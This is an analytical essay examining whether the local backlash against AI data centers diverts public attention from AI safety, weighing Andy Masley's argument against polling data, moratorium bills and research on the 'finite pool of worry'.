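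*Pausing isn't policy*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, is more skeptical of Sanders himself. It points out that in one statement he begins with the environment and electricity costs and gets to AI safety last, and that he treats Denver's moratorium as a vindication even though Denver acted over land use and electricity. His bill's findings, by contrast, are almost entirely about job losses and catastrophic risks. Sanders apparently uses different arguments on different occasions, and voters are more likely to hear the statement than to read the bill.

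Some people who worry about advanced AI think the backlash could increase demand for rules on models. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, suggests allying with data center opponents. The writer imagines asking a county commissioner to add a clause to a local ban, barring companies from offering untested models there. The county probably couldn't enforce the clause, but the writer mainly wants people to start asking what an untested model is.

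This is the best answer to Masley's argument because it rests on the idea that public attention can grow. Someone who comes to a meeting about a noisy data center may leave with an opinion about AI testing. But somebody at the meeting has to bring up testing, and Masley would object if they won people over with false claims about water.

### Treating data centers as evil

Masley's last worry is that people who see data centers as demons could find it hard to think calmly about the options governments may face later. He mentions AI 2040, a scenario he calls very extreme, in which data centers eventually manage the vast majority of the world's economic activity. He doesn't predict that this will happen or say whether it would be good. But if data centers became anything like that important, citizens would need to understand what was happening inside them.

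Masley gives two examples. One is the question of where data centers should be. If the backlash drives them abroad, AI companies will be able to train more models outside the reach of the US government. He isn't sure whether that would be bad, because he worries about concentration of power. He wants voters to weigh where data centers should go, and thinks they won't if their only aim is to get rid of them.

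The other example is tracking who is training which models. Training frontier models currently requires a few huge campuses that are hard to hide because of their size and the heat they give off. Masley considers this lucky, since a government that wanted to regulate training would know where to look. Pressure to spread the computing across smaller buildings, or to move it to space, would make training harder to track. For example, New York's one-year pause on permits applies only to data centers that use at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. A developer could avoid a rule like that by building several smaller data centers.

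But public hostility can also produce better monitoring. Under Sanders's moratorium bill, the Secretary of Energy would publish a quarterly report on every AI data center in the country, covering its finances, energy use, water, noise, cooling chemicals and jobs. The Secretary could also issue subpoenas and conduct inspections. Congress probably wouldn't demand this much information if nobody objected to data centers. The bill doesn't require the reports to include which models a company is training or how much computing it uses for them. Regulators would know where the large sites were but would still have to find out what was happening inside them, so the bill gives some support to both Masley and his critics.

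This is the most speculative of his four arguments because it depends on what governments will need to decide years from now and on whether public anger will last that long. His more immediate concern, as AI Summer's *Andy Masley on the data center backlash* (2026) summarizes, is that distorted debate will lead to "wild overreaches and confused responses." Lawmakers could neglect real problems such as construction runoff and gas turbines in neighborhoods where the air is already polluted.

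### The case for a national moratorium

Masley says the main way he could be badly wrong is if the backlash leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods abroad. The controls he has in mind would make it harder for China to catch up. He thinks this combination might be good policy, but adds, "I don't know."

A national moratorium would avoid the main weakness of local bans, which is that developers can move to another county or state. It would also stop new training campuses along with the data centers that serve users. Export controls would make it harder to move the work abroad, since American companies would have trouble getting chips for overseas data centers. Sanders's bill combines a moratorium with a ban on exporting computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which is broader than a rule aimed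 at China.

A national moratorium on new data centers would leave existing ones running, and their owners could keep training on the chips they already have. They could also shift computing from users to researchers, so the public might lose access to AI before training slowed. The longer the moratorium lasted, the more the lack of new computing would slow training.

Krueger supports a pause but argues that a moratorium on new data centers isn't enough. He and his coauthors propose that manufacturers stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Governments would also have to find and control existing chips, which the researchers think is possible for more than 99.9% of them. If it worked, the plan would restrict training but leave deployment largely in place, whereas Masley expects local bans to do the reverse.

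The exception also complicates his verdict on the backlash. Few members of Congress would be proposing a national moratorium if voters weren't angry about data centers, so the anger Masley considers mistaken may make the policy possible. If the policy would greatly reduce the risk from advanced AI, even a modest chance of passing it could outweigh the harms he describes. That chance looks better than when he wrote the essay in August, because Hawley and several House Democrats are now calling for a moratorium. But President Trump's administration has pushed for more data centers, and without his signature the bill would need two-thirds of both chambers.

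## Does the evidence show that one worry displaces the other?

Masley's argument depends partly on why people oppose data centers, which pollsters asked about repeatedly in 2026. It also depends on whether that opposition makes people worry less about other AI risks, which far fewer researchers have studied.

### How many people object

Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, has tracked a steep rise in opposition to data centers. In August 2025, four in ten registered voters said they would oppose one near where they live. Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026) reports that seven in ten said so in a May 2026 text-message poll of 4,118 voters. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that an August 2026 poll of 2,045 voters put opposition at 75%, with more than six in ten strongly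 opposed.

Gallup got a similar result in a survey from March 2 to 18, in which 71% of adults opposed AI data centers in their local area (*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

Other pollsters found much less opposition. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters from May 10 to 20. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* reports that 34% opposed a data center near their home and 38% supported one. Milltown recruited people from online panels and oversampled five states with current projects, but neither choice obviously explains why it found half as much opposition as Heatmap did in the same month. A poll in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, put opposition at 46% in August. The level of opposition is therefore uncertain, but the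 rise is better established because several pollsters found one when they repeated their own questions.

Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data center near their home. Others probably live near one without knowing it, since the Pew Research Center estimates that around 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, as Fortune (2026) reports. People who don't know of a nearby data center can't be objecting to its noise, so most opponents must be reacting to what they have heard or what they expect. This fits Masley's explanation that years of alarming news coverage turned people against the buildings, but it fits equally well with the idea that data centers have become a symbol of AI.

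### What opponents say

Masley thinks opponents of data centers mostly mean what they say about water, power and bills. His best evidence is an April Gallup survey in which 2,054 adults explained their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, 22% mentioned quality of life, 20% costs and 16% pollution. Gallup sorted the answers about AI into two overlapping groups, so Masley calculates that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI at all. He also cites a July Fox News poll in which voters mostly gave the direct effects of data centers as their main reason.

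This is good evidence that most people don't give AI as their reason. But only 18% of the opponents Gallup surveyed named water specifically, so AI came up about as often as water, the issue Masley has written most about.

The format of a question also changes the answer. In June, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked 3,200 adults how much each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced their judgment. Close to 80% of opponents said they had considered all five. But when asked to explain themselves in their own words, opponents most often used the words "water," "resources" and "environment." Someone could therefore cite the survey as evidence that AI matters to most opponents or that it matters to few.

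Another weakness of lists is that people tend to agree with whatever is on them. In July, *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a poll for the AI policy advocacy group ARI, gave 2,202 registered voters a list of possible effects of data centers, and at least 73% were concerned about each one. Deals made without public input, which neither Masley nor his critics emphasize, worried 77% of voters, the same share as higher electricity bills.

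### Is it really about AI?

The main rival explanation is that people oppose data centers because they distrust AI, tech companies, big money and new construction in general. On this view, they cite water to justify a distrust they already had. People can't vote on an AI model, so a council meeting where they can try to stop a building gives them a way to act. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviewed anti-AI advocates in Washington early in 2026, told 80,000 Hours that protests may not be the smartest way to make AI safer but are "the only levers that people feel that they have access to."

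The city council in Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, passed a data center moratorium in June after an outcry over a 5-megawatt project, though the largest data centers use hundreds of megawatts. Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* reports that most of the 20 or so speakers complained about noise and electricity, but one objected that "these data centers are for AI."

The claim that people simply dislike new construction is the weakest part of this explanation. ITIF's poll covered ten kinds of local development, and data centers had the least support by a wide margin. Gallup found that 71% of respondents opposed a data center in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant.

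Masley makes a similar argument about tech companies. If people opposed data centers to get back at the companies that build them, he would expect those companies to be unpopular. But only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. Even Facebook, which 22% view very unfavorably, has 13 points more approval than disapproval, while data centers have 60 points more disapproval than approval. Amazon warehouses are among the most popular buildings in the country, although blocking one would hurt Amazon more directly than blocking a data center would.

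These numbers rule out a widespread grudge against particular companies, but people can like a company's deliveries and still distrust its political power. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 52% of voters considered Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, up from 35% in 2019. Masley discounts questions like this because almost any industry sounds bad with "big" in front of it. That could explain a low rating in any one year, but not a 17-point rise. Part of the rise may come from a shift in voters' views of government, since Fox made them choose between the two.

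The evidence on AI itself favors Masley more clearly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one of 1,320 adults from June 16 to July 19. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, while the share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Growing fear of AI therefore can't easily explain the growing opposition to data centers, but growing anger about power bills might. Heatmap found that the share of people who blamed data centers "a lot" for their power bills rose from 28% to more than half between August 2025 and May 2026.

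Annenberg also found that 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who never use it. Yet 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, almost the same as the 64% of nonusers. If attitudes to AI drove most of the opposition, that second gap should be wider. It may be wider among people of the same age, because adults under 30 are the most opposed to data centers and may also use AI more.

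A June poll for the advocacy group Climate Power supports the same conclusion. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) found that voters supported data centers nationally by 43% to 34% but opposed them in their own community by 44% to 35%. Someone who wanted to stop AI would have little reason to care where a data center was built. Milltown's results are harder to explain this way, because 49% of its respondents supported a moratorium on new data centers and only 34% opposed a data center near home. At least 15% of respondents must have wanted a moratorium without objecting to a data center nearby, so their reasons can't be purely local.

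### What stated reasons can't settle

People often don't know why they hold an opinion, and rebutting a reason they sincerely give may not change their mind. Gallup's data weakly supports this. Environmental concern clearly matters, since 78% of people who worry about the quality of the environment oppose a local data center, but so do 52% of people who don't.

A better test is to remove the problem people complain about and see whether they still object. The Rainey Center, a right-leaning policy group, told voters about a pledge by tech companies to pay the full cost of connecting data centers to the grid. Heatmap reports that this made voters more likely to support data centers, but doesn't say by how much. The University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, while 22% wanted more than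 $1 million. These answers are hypothetical, but many people seem to have objections that money could resolve, while a sizable minority seem to have objections that it couldn't. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, describes earlier research on public opinion as limited and interprets it as showing that people accept data centers under certain conditions.

Masley is probably right that most opponents aren't secretly worried about advanced AI. The rival explanation more convincingly explains why claims about water and power spread so easily. Masley notes that AI data centers poll worse than traditional ones, though he thinks their size could be the reason. He also suggests that people's mixed opinions of AI give them little motive to check what they hear about data centers. If so, distrust helps people accept the claims, which then become their actual reasons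 for objecting.

Masley's reading of the polls makes one of his worries harder to defend. He fears that a moratorium would satisfy voters who want the government to act on AI. But if voters mainly want lower bills and more water, a moratorium would address those demands and leave any demand for AI rules unchanged. His fear makes more sense if the rival explanation is right and people who are afraid of AI are focusing their political efforts on zoning. He could reply that voters who rarely think about AI may not distinguish between the two demands.

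### Do people have a limited supply of worry?

Most research on whether one worry displaces another is about climate change. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test this because it added a major new worry within weeks. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, studied the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The researchers conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

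Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, found the same pattern in Britain. They surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. Three of their four measures of how serious people considered climate change didn't change significantly, and the fourth fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

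Other studies did find some displacement of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety during surges of COVID-19, although the link weakened in 2021 and 2022. Błaszczyk and Dyczek's review, *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (2025), found mixed evidence. Concern about climate change seemed to fall in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008. In a more recent experiment, mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. But a study of several European countries found that concern about climate change rose during the pandemic.

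The distinction between worry and attention helps Masley, because in the AI safety essay he calls public attention "a scarce resource." Someone can stay worried about advanced AI while spending their only free evening of the month at a hearing about water. Concern about advanced AI may also be easier to displace than concern about climate change was. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020, and far fewer people have worried about advanced AI for that long.

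But COVID-19 and climate change are separate problems, whereas data centers exist largely to run AI. A person who follows a fight over a data center will probably hear more about AI, including its risks. Studies of the pandemic can't show whether that effect is larger than the loss of attention.

### Testing it on AI

The experiments closest to this question, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested a common complaint about people like Masley, that talk of human extinction distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing.

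The researchers recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments in 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated outcomes by whether AI could cause them, how likely they were or how much they would matter.

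As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

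Masley claims the reverse, that a present concern draws attention away from a future one, and the result could differ in that direction. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential risks whichever headlines they read, so a few headlines about extinction may have been too weak to displace a worry that was already strong. The study's immediate harms were also things like bias, misinformation and job losses, rather than water or electricity bills. Hoes and Gilardi published their data, so other researchers could check whether the group that read about immediate harms became less concerned about existential risk.

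The experiments also let people rate every problem as serious, so they don't show what happens when legislators and advocacy groups have to choose what to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, counts the experiments as evidence against simple distraction in individuals but considers the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention an open question.

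Annenberg's surveys bear more directly on data centers. Between the two surveys, opposition to data centers rose by 12 points, while the share of Americans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%. If opposition to data centers were displacing concern about AI, that share should have fallen. This is the best evidence against Masley on displacement, but it isn't strong. News about AI might have increased the demand for regulation if data centers hadn't been taking up attention. People can also tell a pollster that the government does too little without voting accordingly, and Masley is worried about what they will vote for.

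The same surveys cast doubt on his idea that people who avoid chatbots are harder to convince about AI risk. Nonusers were much more likely than heavy users to expect AI to harm the country, even after Annenberg accounted for age, party, education and several other differences. People who already dislike AI probably avoid it, so this doesn't show that using chatbots makes anyone complacent. People can also expect AI to harm the country without taking AGI seriously. But avoiding chatbots doesn't stop people from thinking AI is dangerous in some way.

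To test Masley's actual claim, researchers would show some people stories about data centers and water, show others something unrelated, and then ask everyone to divide a fixed amount of money or lobbying time among several AI problems.

### Others who worry about distraction

Schneier and Sanders, who worry that data centers obscure corporate power, make one of Masley's favorite arguments when they point out that heating buildings produces 10% of global carbon emissions, far more than AI, and that heat pumps could cut this to a fifth. They also agree with him that local opposition rarely stops a well-funded project. Masley thinks companies that meet opposition mostly go elsewhere, but Schneier and Sanders describe them fighting back. After officials in Saline Township, Michigan, a town of 3,000 people, voted against a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued and forced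 a settlement that let them build.

Schneier and Sanders disagree with Masley about advanced AI. They think AI companies profit from the idea that their products are powerful enough to be dangerous. They don't want elections to turn into "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence," so they would probably see Masley's priorities as another distraction. Their claim about distraction is plausible but, like his, lacks evidence. They don't show that people who oppose data centers care less about corporate power as a result.

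Sun is closer to Masley. She told 80,000 Hours that focusing on laws about data centers' water use would be a "total misallocation of legislative energy," and that limited political attention could go to marginal issues. But she describes people in AI safety as "somewhat divided" on the backlash. Some, including people at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, have allied with groups mainly concerned with children's safety or the environment. Those groups already have members and contacts in government. Sun thinks broad public anger can coexist with careful work on AI policy.

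Sun differs from Masley on motives. The advocates she met saw AI as another way for a small, wealthy elite to take control at everyone else's expense. Both accounts can be true, because Sun was mostly describing organized groups in Washington, while Masley relies on polls of ordinary voters. A union lobbyist may be fighting corporate power while a homeowner on the same side is worried about an electricity bill.

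The AI Now Institute explicitly treats resistance to data centers as a way to contest corporate power. In the institute's *The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy* (2025), Kate Brennan and Alli Finn write that the largest data centers "primarily benefit the wealthiest corporations in the world." They want local campaigns to "build collective power to redirect the industry's trajectory." They also object to the data centers' pollution, water use and energy costs, so they openly oppose both corporate power and the buildings' direct effects.

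Masley shares AI Now's concern that blocked projects move elsewhere, but he rejects most of what it says about local harm. AI Now's policy toolkit covers rules for the technology as well as for data centers, and includes a chapter on protecting constituents from AI harms. Masley expects less from local campaigns and sees no reason to think the backlash will move toward AI safety on its own. Following campaigners for a few years after they win or lose a local fight would show how many go on to work on other AI issues.
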